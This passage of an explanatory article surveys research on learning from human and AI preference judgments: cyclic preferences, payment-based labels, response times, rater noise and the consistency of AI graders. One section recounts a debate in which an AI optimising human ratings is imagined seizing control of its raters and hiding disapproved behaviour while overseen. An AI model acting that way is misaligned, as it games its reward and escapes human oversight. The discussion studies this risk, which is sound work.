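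*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches by splitting each preference into a difference between scores and a cyclic remainder. For the example above, least squares gives scores of 0.07, −0.13 and 0.07, and the remainder is a cycle in which each action beats the next by 0.4. With one small language model, this hybrid scored 1.23 percent higher on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Agents trained with it also did better than agents trained with either part alone, but the researchers also changed the training method by introducing the cyclic part gradually. The small gain on RewardBench 2 is what one would expect if most preferences about answers fit a single score fairly well.

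The best theoretical case for the game applies when people disagree with each other. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, and ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. If β measures how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1, then for large β Nash learning always achieves at least about 2/β of the best possible average. No method can guarantee more when each user makes only one comparison. With a single reward model, the share can fall to about 1/β, and to far less when the agent must also stay close to its original version. These worst cases don't arise if all users share the same utilities, because enough comparisons would then reveal the true scores. The result therefore supports using the game for a varied public, but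 not for one overseer who makes mistakes.

In all of these experiments, a program or a trained model made the comparisons during training, so the results don't show how well the game works when a person gives contradictory answers.

### Should the overseer resolve the contradiction instead?

A simpler response to a cycle is to show it to the overseer and ask which answer was wrong. The agent can then see what changed and why, whereas an equilibrium hides the contradiction in a set of probabilities. The overseer may even want to make the correction, like the student in Tversky's experiment who attributed the cycles to a mistake.

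Correcting contradictory judgments may come too late. Suppose the agent proposes something new, and the overseer's judgment of it contradicts earlier ones. If the new judgment is right, the earlier rewards should be changed, but they have already shaped the agent. Undoing their effect exactly would require keeping every action, every reward and regular snapshots of the agent, then retraining from an earlier snapshot with the revised rewards, which is expensive for a large model.

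This reply is strongest when the overseer's rewards go straight to the agent. If a reward model or preference model stands in between, the designer can correct the stored comparisons and retrain that model, which usually takes much less work than rewinding the agent. The agent's habits remain, but further training on the corrected reward can weaken them. It can't undo an irreversible action that the agent took in the meantime.

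A more serious difficulty is that there may be no mistake to find. The adviser who always picked the nearer meeting place produced a cycle without making a mistake, and a group of people who each have a consistent ranking can do the same. They could all check their answers and find nothing to change. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in a language model's choices may also be better explained by a mixture of several consistent rankings than by one confused ranking. Asking an AI judge of this kind to be consistent might just make it drop all but one of its rankings. People under pressure may do something similar. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, most of the people the experimenter pressed changed their answers, but the new answers weren't necessarily closer to what they valued.

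A group of 16 answers contains 560 triples, so nobody could review every contradiction. The game can help the overseer choose which ones to review. A cycle among the answers that the agent plays at the equilibrium is worth reviewing, because it directly affects what the agent does. The overseer can ignore a cycle among answers that all lose to some better answer, since it has no effect on the agent.

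Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, automate a related search. They train several preference models on the same data and have two language models play a different game. One writes an answer, and the other looks for an alternative that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible. Humans can then be asked to judge the resulting comparisons. In small experiments with a simulated judge, the search found more cases in which the preference models' average verdict was wrong. It can miss mistakes that all the preference models share, which probably include any the overseer made consistently in the original data.

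## What is lost if nobody records how much better one option is?

Even an overseer whose judgments are always consistent can leave out information an agent needs by recording only which option is better. Training changes a language model's answers to many prompts at once, and it often makes some of them worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test comparisons through an ordinary run of DPO. The average loss fell, but it rose for 27 percent of the prompts. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much each improvement and each decline matters, which can't be determined from a record of which answers were preferred.

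The proof that no training method can make up for the missing information needs only two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about the dose of a medicine and the other for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and Model 2 writes the better poem. Two overseers, a pharmacist and a greeting-card publisher, agree on both points, but the pharmacist would rather have Model 1 and the publisher would rather have Model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that learns only from comparisons must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two overseers agree on every one.

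The proof covers only choices between answers to the same prompt. If someone asked the overseers whether they would rather have the good dose with the bad poem or the bad dose with the good poem, their answers would differ, even though this choice doesn't involve numbers either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles infer amounts from choices in much the same way. Whitfill and Slocum apply the same four axioms to preferences between whole models, and show that a model's value is then a sum of rewards for its answers to each prompt. Adding a constant to every reward on one prompt doesn't change how the models compare, so the overseer never has to say how good an answer is in absolute terms. But the differences on all prompts must be in the same units.

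In one illustration, Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and Model B does better on two other prompts, each by 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A's total improvement is 100 and B's is 0.4. The amounts can be very rough here, since A would still come out ahead if the overseer had valued the medical correction at 1 instead of 100. This is a good reply to researchers who avoid amounts because people give them unreliably, but it works only when the stakes differ greatly between prompts. If A's improvement were worth 1.0 and B's were worth 0.6 and 0.3, a modest error could change which model comes out ahead.

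When many people vote on two answers, the votes also don't record how much better each person thinks their choice is. If 60 percent prefer the first by 1 point and 40 percent prefer the second by 1 point, the first is better on average. If the 40 percent prefer the second by 10 points instead, the second is better by 3.4 points on average but gets only 40 percent of the votes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person can't even distinguish a group that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. They add that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such groups apart.

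### Why near-unanimous choices don't reveal importance

The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one option is from how often people choose it over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the model scores the two improvements as equally large.

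The share of wins depends on how easy a difference is to see as well as on how much it matters. The spelling mistake is easy to judge because nothing else differs between the answers, as with the phone plans that differed mainly in one price. Even if the share of wins tracked importance, it would carry little information near 100 percent. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 6 produces a wrong choice about once in 400 judgments, and a lead of 10 about once in 22,000. Someone who judged each pair 100 times would probably make no mistakes on either, and most data sets contain each pair only once.

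A reward model may recover some of the missing information by generalizing. Suppose people compare an answer with the right dose and a spelling mistake to one with the wrong dose and perfect spelling. They will choose the right dose, and the reward model may learn that doses matter more than spelling on other prompts too. Whitfill and Slocum's proof doesn't exclude this, because it allows an overseer to weigh prompts in any way. But this generalization requires that the data include such pairs and that a feature be worth about the same wherever it occurs.

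### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrow a method from economics called willingness to pay. A labeler ranks two answers and states the most they would spend to get the better one instead of the worse. Dollar amounts show how much better an answer is more clearly than ratings do, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for small sums, while an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

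Write *w* for the payment that would take someone from answer *y* to answer *y*′ on prompt *x*. Training then looks for rewards *r* that make the sum of these squared errors as small as possible:

( *r*(*x*, *y*′) − *r*(*x*, *y*) − *w* )²

If the payment is 5 and the reward gap is 2, the squared-error penalty is 9. The penalty falls to zero at a gap of 5 and rises back to 9 at a gap of 8. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the improvement is trivial. The average payment is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so unbiased noise cancels out with enough data. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate payments for every prompt and answer, this method always finds the model the overseer likes best. They also adapted it to train a language model directly, as DPO does.

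Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, named payments for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the better answer. In a pair drawn at random from those with high payments, one answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the labeler valued the better answer at 6.34. In a pair with a low payment, 0.13, two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family" differed mostly in formality.

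To make the labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in scale between labelers, such as those an arbitrary anchor can create, but it can also remove real differences in importance. If one labeler got medical questions and another got requests for poems, a typical improvement to a poem would count as much as a typical medical correction. Assigning pairs to labelers at random would largely prevent this.

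### Do payments lead to better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. Labelers gave a choice and a payment for every prompt, and also said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum then used either the choices or the payments to decide how much weight to give each model. Across 401 cases, using the payments favored the model the labeler preferred overall 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent using the choices.

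The two methods favored the same model in 353 of these cases, so the amounts usually made no difference. In the other 48, the payments were right 44 times and the choices 16 times. The total exceeds 48 because both answers counted as right when a labeler liked the models equally. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the standard was a judgment of the whole model rather than the payments themselves. But the labelers may have remembered their payments and made the overall judgment fit. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which makes an overestimate more likely.

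They then trained a language model on the full data set, once with choices and once with payments. Most rows below show how often the trained model ranked the better of two answers first:

| Measure | Choices only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All test pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
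| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if payments shifted the training toward important improvements and away from style. But both models barely beat chance on the full set of test pairs, and the results depended heavily on the penalty for departing from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the payment-trained model got 65 percent of pairs right and the other got 50 percent. With a stronger penalty, both got 34 percent, much worse than chance. Differences of two or three points are hard to trust when one setting changes the results this much. The labels were also noisy. One person labeled each training pair, and on a small set that several people labeled, they agreed about 67 percent of the time.

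The payment-trained model's squared error on pairs held back from training was 56 percent smaller than the other model's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign that the payments contain real information about preference strength. However, the error was measured against the payments, and only one of the two models had learned to match them. Suppose the payments were pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model that predicted zero for every pair would have an average squared error of 1, while a model whose predictions varied as much as the payments but were unrelated to them would have an error of 2. The first model would look 50 percent better without containing any information about what people want.

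They also found that the payments had thinner tails than the logistic curve, and they treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model describes how judgments of a single pair vary, not how the gaps vary from pair to pair, which depends on which answers people happened to see.

In a simulation, a reward model provided the feedback in place of human labelers. One language model learned from the exact gap between the rewards of two answers, and another learned only from which reward was higher. The model trained on gaps ended with a 50 percent higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that gaps would be worth collecting even if only a tenth as many could be collected as choices. But the gaps in the simulation contained no human error, and the reward model that supplied them also scored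 the results. With human labelers, the advantage on close pairs would be much smaller, since a choice between them carries 64 percent as much information as an equally noisy measurement of the gap.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Dividing by the standard deviation removes exaggeration if people inflate every amount by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate more for improvements that sound important.

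In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave people a reason to be accurate. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. One model was then drawn at random, and they would buy it only if their bid covered a price that the bid couldn't affect. Someone who bid $8 when the price was $3 would pay $3. An honest bid is best because a lower one risks missing a subscription worth having and a higher one risks overpaying. These bids measure the value of a whole model, which is what Whitfill and Slocum want to know, but they don't show which answers made the model valuable.

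### Measuring with a fixed yardstick

Christiano had suggested measuring comparisons in dollars for a different reason. An agent that is unsure what its overseer values has to combine the preferences of several possible overseers, and the unit of measurement determines how much weight each one gets. If the agent knew its overseer's preferences, the unit wouldn't matter, because switching from dollars to cents would leave every decision the same.

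Christiano measures the difference between two actions as the number of dollars that would make the user indifferent between them. For large sums, where each extra dollar may be worth less than the one before, the overseer can instead say what chance of getting the better action is worth one dollar. If a 1 percent chance is worth a dollar, the difference is 100.

This goes wrong if the overseer might come to think that dollars are almost worthless. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the overseer values action A at $10 more than action B, and a 1 percent chance that the overseer cares so little about money that they would give up $5,000 for a slight improvement from A to B. The expected lead is $9.90 for A and $50 for B, so the agent chooses B even though the overseer probably prefers A.

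A yardstick whose value stays about the same in every case avoids this problem. Christiano suggests a basket of goods, such as a minute of the user's time plus 0.1 percent of the day's income. Suppose either overseer would give up ten minutes for the action they prefer. Measured in time alone, A leads by 9.9 minutes to 0.1. Christiano adds that if different yardsticks lead to very different behavior, the designer needs to think carefully about how to apply reinforcement learning.

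The unit of measurement also affects how much weight an agent gives each user. In dollars, a user who would pay $50 for a small convenience counts ten times as much as one who would pay $5, even if they differ only in wealth. Whitfill and Slocum's division by the standard deviation also sets a unit, one that gives each labeler's typical improvement the same value. Some of their labelers set one reference improvement equal to 1 and valued everything else against it, instead of using money.

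### Decisions worth a cent and decisions worth $10,000

A designer who records these amounts faces a new difficulty if the amounts vary enormously. Christiano imagines an agent whose user would pay only one cent to change some decisions and $10,000 to change others. If both kinds of decision were equally common, the agent could ignore the small ones. But if it makes a million one-cent decisions for every $10,000 decision, each kind is worth $10,000 in total, and the agent has to do well on both.

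Ordinary training handles this badly because the agent almost never meets the large decision, and when it does, the reward is a million times the usual size. Christiano's solution is importance sampling, which shows the agent high-stakes decisions more often and scales their rewards down by the same factor:

| | One-cent decisions | $10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share of decisions | almost all | 1 in a million |
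| Share in training | half | half |
| Reward in training | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Average contribution per training example | 1 cent | 1 cent |

The large decision now comes up 500,000 times as often, so its reward is divided by 500,000. The small decisions come up half as often, so their reward doubles. Each kind still contributes the same amount on average, but the typical (root-mean-square) reward falls from about $10 to 2 cents, which makes learning far steadier. This adjustment is impossible with a bare list of winners, in which the million small decisions would outweigh the large one.

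The designer has to recognize high-stakes decisions before sampling them. Rohin Shah, who summarized Christiano's essay, suggested shrinking an unexpectedly large reward and then showing the agent that situation more often, but did not yet see how to make this work. Showing a decision 500,000 times also repeats any mistake the overseer made in judging it. For very rare decisions with very high stakes, Christiano recommends simulations, and expects fundamental limits to how well an agent can learn from so few examples.

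### Other signs of preference strength

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that people may find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to put a number on it, and many data sets already contain such grades. But it is hard to know how large a difference each grade represents. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues used again for HelpSteer3-Preference, treats the steps between grades as equal. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* warns that its test of the grades in that data set doesn't show that the steps are equal. Using grades only as a filter avoids the problem but wastes data. After dropping the slight preferences, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 291 of the 673 pairs that had a winner.

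Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask which of two preferences is stronger, such as A over B or C over D. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the answer supplies what the pharmacist's and the card publisher's choices left out. During training, the reward gap for the weaker preference becomes a margin that the gap for the stronger one should exceed. Nobody has to rate either preference's strength with a number.

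The question may be hard to answer, though. The answer depends on four items instead of two, so if each has an independent error of *s*, the error in the comparison is 2*s* instead of 1.41*s*. Chittepu and colleagues did not test whether people could answer it. They derived the answers from scores that language models had given, or asked a language model directly. With answers derived from scores, one version of the method picked the better response about 8 percentage points more often than the best alternative. When a language model answered directly, only the quality of the trained model's own writing improved.

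Response time costs nothing extra to record. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) proposed using it because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, rely on a diffusion model of choice. In this model, evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the gap in reward, with random jitter, and the person decides when it reaches a boundary. If the boundary is 1 unit away, the gap equals the average choice (+1 for one option and −1 for the other) divided by the average decision time:

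| Gap | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Choices alone could hardly distinguish the Bradley-Terry leads of 6 and 10, which correspond to gaps of 3 and 5, but the decision times for those gaps differ by 40 percent. Sawarni and colleagues show that when gaps are large, their method needs far less data than one that uses choices alone. However, they simulated the response times, even in an experiment with real pairs of images.

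*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can reveal the average preference of a varied group even if each person makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious, meaning they share the same boundary. In a test on 98 people who chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, the method's estimate matched the direction of the group's average preference slightly better than an estimate from choices alone. The similarity was 0.998 against about 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match.

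Response time is less promising for judging an AI system's answers. A reader can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to find a wrong dose, so response time would make the spelling mistake look more important. Whitfill and Slocum found the same problem with the share of wins, which also confuses how easy a choice was with how much it mattered.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested several signs of how strong a preference was, using real human judgments of text with four people judging each pair. They ranked comparisons by strength and trained reward models to score the two texts further apart when the preference was stronger. Response time worked poorly, even when they compared times only within the same person's work, perhaps because people also had other questions to answer. Stated strength, "slight" or "clear", raised the score on RewardBench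 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.414). Agreement among the four people raised it by 3.0 points, and with this signal the reward model needed about 30 percent fewer pairs to match ordinary training.

Measuring agreement is expensive because several people must judge every pair. Agreement also does not show how much better one option is, since four people would agree about the spelling mistake as readily as about the dangerous advice. RewardBench 2, like the original RewardBench, does not score whether the gaps are the right size, so the gain may have come from relying less on doubtful comparisons rather than from learning which improvements matter most.

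## Can averaging, better statistics or AI graders remove the errors?

Having several people judge every answer is expensive, but their average is less noisy than a single judgment. Suppose *n* people rate an answer, each with an independent random error of standard deviation *s*, and they all share a bias *b*. Their average then has a mean squared error of

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

With *s* = 15 points and *b* = 3, a single rating has a typical error of 15.3 points, and the average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 4.2. Averaging 225 ratings cuts the noise to 1 point but leaves a typical error of 3.2, and more ratings cannot bring it below 3.

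If raters score every answer 3 points too high, the order of the answers stays the same and the bias does little harm. A bias toward only some answers, such as those that sound confident, is more harmful because it can change the order.

Raters can also go wrong together on one answer and not on the next, perhaps because none of them knows about a certain drug interaction. Let *c* be the correlation between two raters' errors on the same answer. Leaving out any fixed bias, the variance of their average is

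*s*²(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

With *c* = 0.1, the average of ten raters has a typical error of 6.5 points, compared with 4.7 if they were independent. At that value of *c*, the error stays above 4.7 however many raters are added, so past a certain point a designer gains more from raters with different knowledge than from more raters of the same kind.

Many data sets contain only one rating of each answer, but a reward model can still average out noise because it learns from many similar answers. Suppose people rate 5,000 confident answers and 5,000 hesitant ones, once each, and give the confident ones 3 points too many. Rating noise adds an error of only 0.3 points to the difference between the two group averages, so the reward model can learn the undeserved 3-point bonus quite precisely, and more ratings would only make its estimate of that bonus more precise.

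### Systematic errors under strong optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", as quoted in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. The most accurate model of their ratings has to predict these errors too, so it gives high scores to whatever people overrate. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people who gave them.

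Eli, the questioner in the dialogue, doesn't see why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic, since it would presumably just lose some value in the places where it is wrong. His respondent agrees that an error is harmless if it is small everywhere, but thinks the word "bias" misleadingly suggests that ratings are roughly right. In many situations, the respondent says, human ratings are nowhere near what people want.

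An invented example shows why the location of the errors matters so much. Suppose the true quality of answers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ratings add ordinary noise of the same size. One answer in 1,000 falls into a blind spot. Such an answer is 5 points worse than it would otherwise be, but every rater scores it 15 points too high. This is the average true quality of the top-rated answer:

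| Answers to choose from | Without the blind spot | With the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −3.9 |

The blind spot inflates ratings by only 0.015 points on average, and a test on 100 random answers would miss it nine times out of ten. It hardly matters when picking the best of ten answers but decides the result when picking from 10,000.

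The respondent's own examples are milder. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95 percent of the day in line but remember the lines as perhaps 30 percent of it, so a rating given afterward overstates how enjoyable the day was. People also misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness. These examples make it plausible that ratings and well-being differ, but they don't show that the difference becomes lethal.

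The respondent adds that whenever ratings and well-being differ during training, an AI that pursues ratings earns more reward than one that pursues well-being. A powerful AI that had learned to pursue ratings might seize control of the raters. Eli replies that trainers would score such behavior very badly, and that an AI might keep a simple aversion to hurting people that it acquired early on. The respondent answers that punishing the behavior in a simulation might only teach the AI that the real raters disapprove while they are still in charge. Eli finds the argument plausible but remains unsure that it describes real systems.

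The respondent also concedes that Yudkowsky's claim covers only an AI that optimizes hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training on human labels creates such an AI. *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a similar objection. But the blind spot in the example does damage whether or not training creates such an AI, as long as something selects strongly for high ratings.

Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about how bad strong selection has to be. One pointed out that if extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely overrated ones, choosing the highest rating keeps working however hard one selects, even if ratings aren't roughly right everywhere. In the example above, extremely overrated outcomes are more common. Another commenter objected to treating a rating as true value plus a separate error, because ratings and values may be two different functions that happen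 to agree on familiar cases. In that case, the error tends to be largest where the rating is highest. The first commenter accepted that the weakest part of the argument was assuming that value and error are independent.

### Correcting each rater's scale

Statistics can do more about errors that differ from rater to rater. The usual method subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, and sometimes divides the results by their standard deviation. This works well if raters differ only in strictness and each scores many answers.

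Subtracting each rater's average adds error when raters score few answers, because the average also depends on which answers a rater happened to get. If each rater scores only one answer, the average equals that score, so every corrected score is zero. For larger numbers of answers, suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, and use the earlier figures of 12 points for differences in strictness and 9 for differences in taste. The average of four scores then varies by about 11 points by chance, so subtracting it adds nearly as much error as it removes. With 50 scores, the added error is about 3 points.

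Raters may also use the scale in ways that no simple correction can fix. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) give an example in which one reviewer's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. They also quote John Langford, program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who found that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

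Wang and Shah prove that each rater's scores contain usable information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. This holds even if nothing is known about the raters' scales except that better items get higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings can only guess at random which item is better. Picking the item with the higher score may be no better, because a lenient reviewer's item might always score higher.

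Their solution is to pick the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. If the gap is *x*, one suitable probability is

½ (1 + *x*/(1 + *x*))

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give item A 0.9 and item B 0.7, while a strict one would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets A and the strict one gets B, A leads by 0.8, and the rule correctly picks A 72 percent of the time. If they swap items, B leads by 0.4, and the rule picks A only 36 percent of the time. The average is 54 percent, slightly better than a coin toss. The rule always beats a coin toss because the better item's lead widens when the more generous reviewer scores it, and narrows or reverses when the stricter one does.

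The theorem is surprising, but the practical gain is small. In the same example, one reviewer who scored both items would get the order right every time, so changing who rates what helps far more than a clever formula. Wang and Shah also restrict their argument to work like peer review, where people take their time. They note that in quick paid tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and ranking is often faster. None of these corrections can remove an error that all the raters share, because no rater is free of it and can serve as a reference.

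### Cheap ratings first, comparisons later

Ratings and comparisons have different weaknesses, so a designer might use both. An overseer who wants the two best of 40 answers could compare all 780 pairs, but most of those comparisons would involve clearly weak answers. A quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer would remove many of the weak ones. The best few would all get a thumbs-up, so the overseer would still need comparisons to choose between them.

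*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives a method for dividing a limited budget between ratings and comparisons. The method keeps an estimate of each item's quality and of the uncertainty in that estimate. In each round, it sets a cutoff so that the expected number of items above it equals the number to select. It then adds up how far its current picks might fall below the cutoff and how far the other items might rise above it, and chooses the rating or comparison that should reduce this total the most for its cost. Near the end of the budget, it instead chooses the judgment most likely to improve the final selection immediately.

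Simulations tested the method with 10 to 160 items. A rating of a random item was right 75 percent of the time, and a comparison of two random items was right 85 percent of the time. A comparison cost two or three times as much as a rating, and the budget covered four ratings per item. With 40 items and comparisons at three times the cost of ratings, the budget covered 160 ratings or 53 comparisons.

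In that case, the method spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating them on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparing items near the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi measured how much quality the final selection lost compared with the true best items. Using ratings alone lost between 1.34 and 15.9 times as much as the full method. Using comparisons alone did about as well as the full method when comparisons cost twice as much as ratings. When they cost three times as much as ratings, the loss grew by 57 to 167 percent with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 percent with the full method.

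A designer may not need the full method. A simpler version that used half the budget for ratings and the rest for comparisons did worse in 22 of 24 settings, but by at most 29 percent. Goldberger and Rudi also tested the method with wrong assumptions about its evaluators. It usually still performed well, but when evaluators were much more accurate than assumed, its losses in two of the larger pools were 41 and 74 percent higher than with correct assumptions. After several good items had each received a few thumbs-up, the method's estimates of their quality became overconfident, and it started comparing them before it had rated the others enough.

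All of this evidence comes from simulated evaluators, and the study that Goldberger and Rudi cite for the benefits of combining ratings and comparisons also uses them. In that study, *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, so one model can learn from both formats. When they simulated 100 items and chose what to rate or compare at random, mixing the formats brought no benefit, and comparisons alone did very slightly better.

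Mixing ratings and comparisons outperformed either format alone only after Fageot and colleagues looked for a setting that would favor the mixture. In that setting, a few items were far better than the rest, errors on the top items counted much more, and early ratings determined which pairs to compare. In the most favorable case, the correlation between estimated and true quality rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. It stayed near 0.9 as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget. But the budget allowed 1,000 ratings of each item, each with an independent error. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one person can't realistically give many independent ratings of the same item.

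The plan still makes sense for choosing among many candidates. But people make the final comparisons among answers that already look good, and at that stage a shared preference for confident or long writing can easily outweigh the remaining differences in quality.

### How consistent are AI graders?

A language model can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few human judgments, and it doesn't get tired. But it normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can give the same answer different grades. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three models three times each on identical prompts. On one test, the models had to say whether a summary was consistent with its source. Agreement is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect, and accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

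| AI grader | Agreement with itself | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

On MT-Bench, where graders compare two conversations with a chatbot, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases. Two of its runs therefore agreed, on average, at most 74 percent of the time. The people who repeated their own comparisons after three days agreed with themselves 68 percent of the time, which is not far below that, though the two studies used different material.

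A majority vote helped a little. Turning off the randomness made accuracy slightly worse than in an ordinary run, because it makes the verdict consistent but no more accurate. That makes it a poor choice for training, where recurring mistakes do more harm than varying ones.

Averaging an AI grader's scores has the same limit. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each solution to a space mission problem five times. The reliability was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for an average of five. The standard formula for averaging independent errors gives the same increase: 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937. The higher figure measures how closely another average of five would match, not whether Gemini's idea of a good solution is right.

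Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest study of the difference between consistency and correctness, *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released up to April 2026, with the randomness turned off. Across the 16 models they tested for consistency, agreement between repeated runs averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992, but it was also the most biased by the position of the answers. It favored one position about 69 percent of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias.

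Swapping the order of the answers changed the typical model's verdict in about 9 percent of cases on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. Because the direction of this error is known and reversible, a designer can cancel most of it by having the model judge the answers in both orders, but can't do the same for a bias that nobody has identified.

Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement with people makes AI graders look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human verdicts on MT-Bench 84.9 percent of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.51. They explain the gap by saying that graders would match a third of the verdicts by luck, but that would give a corrected figure of 0.77. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and the corrected figure probably includes them. Human inconsistency also limits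 both figures. If two people agree on 81 percent of MT-Bench pairs without ties, as Zheng and colleagues found, even a perfect grader could not match individual human verdicts much more often than these models do. On JudgeBench, where the labels don't depend on taste, the best models matched about 96 percent of them.

### Grading by checklist

Asking narrower questions makes AI graders much more consistent. A rubric does this by giving the grader a list of criteria to mark one at a time, such as "names the function that causes the bug". In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 marked the same 510 criteria five times and gave the same mark every time on 99.2 percent of them. Different models agreed less with each other. For one pair, agreement corrected for chance was 0.75.

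The wording of the criteria affects how consistently they are graded. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded 200 criteria five times each, 100 written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by the weaker Qwen3-32B. Its verdict changed at least once on 2 percent of Claude's criteria and 9 percent of Qwen's. Clear criteria also help human graders. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which human graders agreed significantly more when they shared a rubric.

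Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list and how many points each item is worth, so the problem of putting numbers on improvements remains. The survey reports that poor rubrics can mislead reward models. Good rubrics take a lot of labor. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues.

Even a little grader noise can matter when the things being graded are similar. *MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for the German public sector, graded samples of answers ten times with GPT-4o Mini. The noise was small enough that the grader could still tell good models from bad ones, but it was about as large as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking.

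AI graders can also all overlook the same interpretation. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Thai bar exam study in which three examiners disagreed about a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's, and none adopted the minority's reading, which was also defensible. Averaging all 26 would have made the majority view look far more certain than it was among the examiners.

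### Are scores or comparisons easier to sway?

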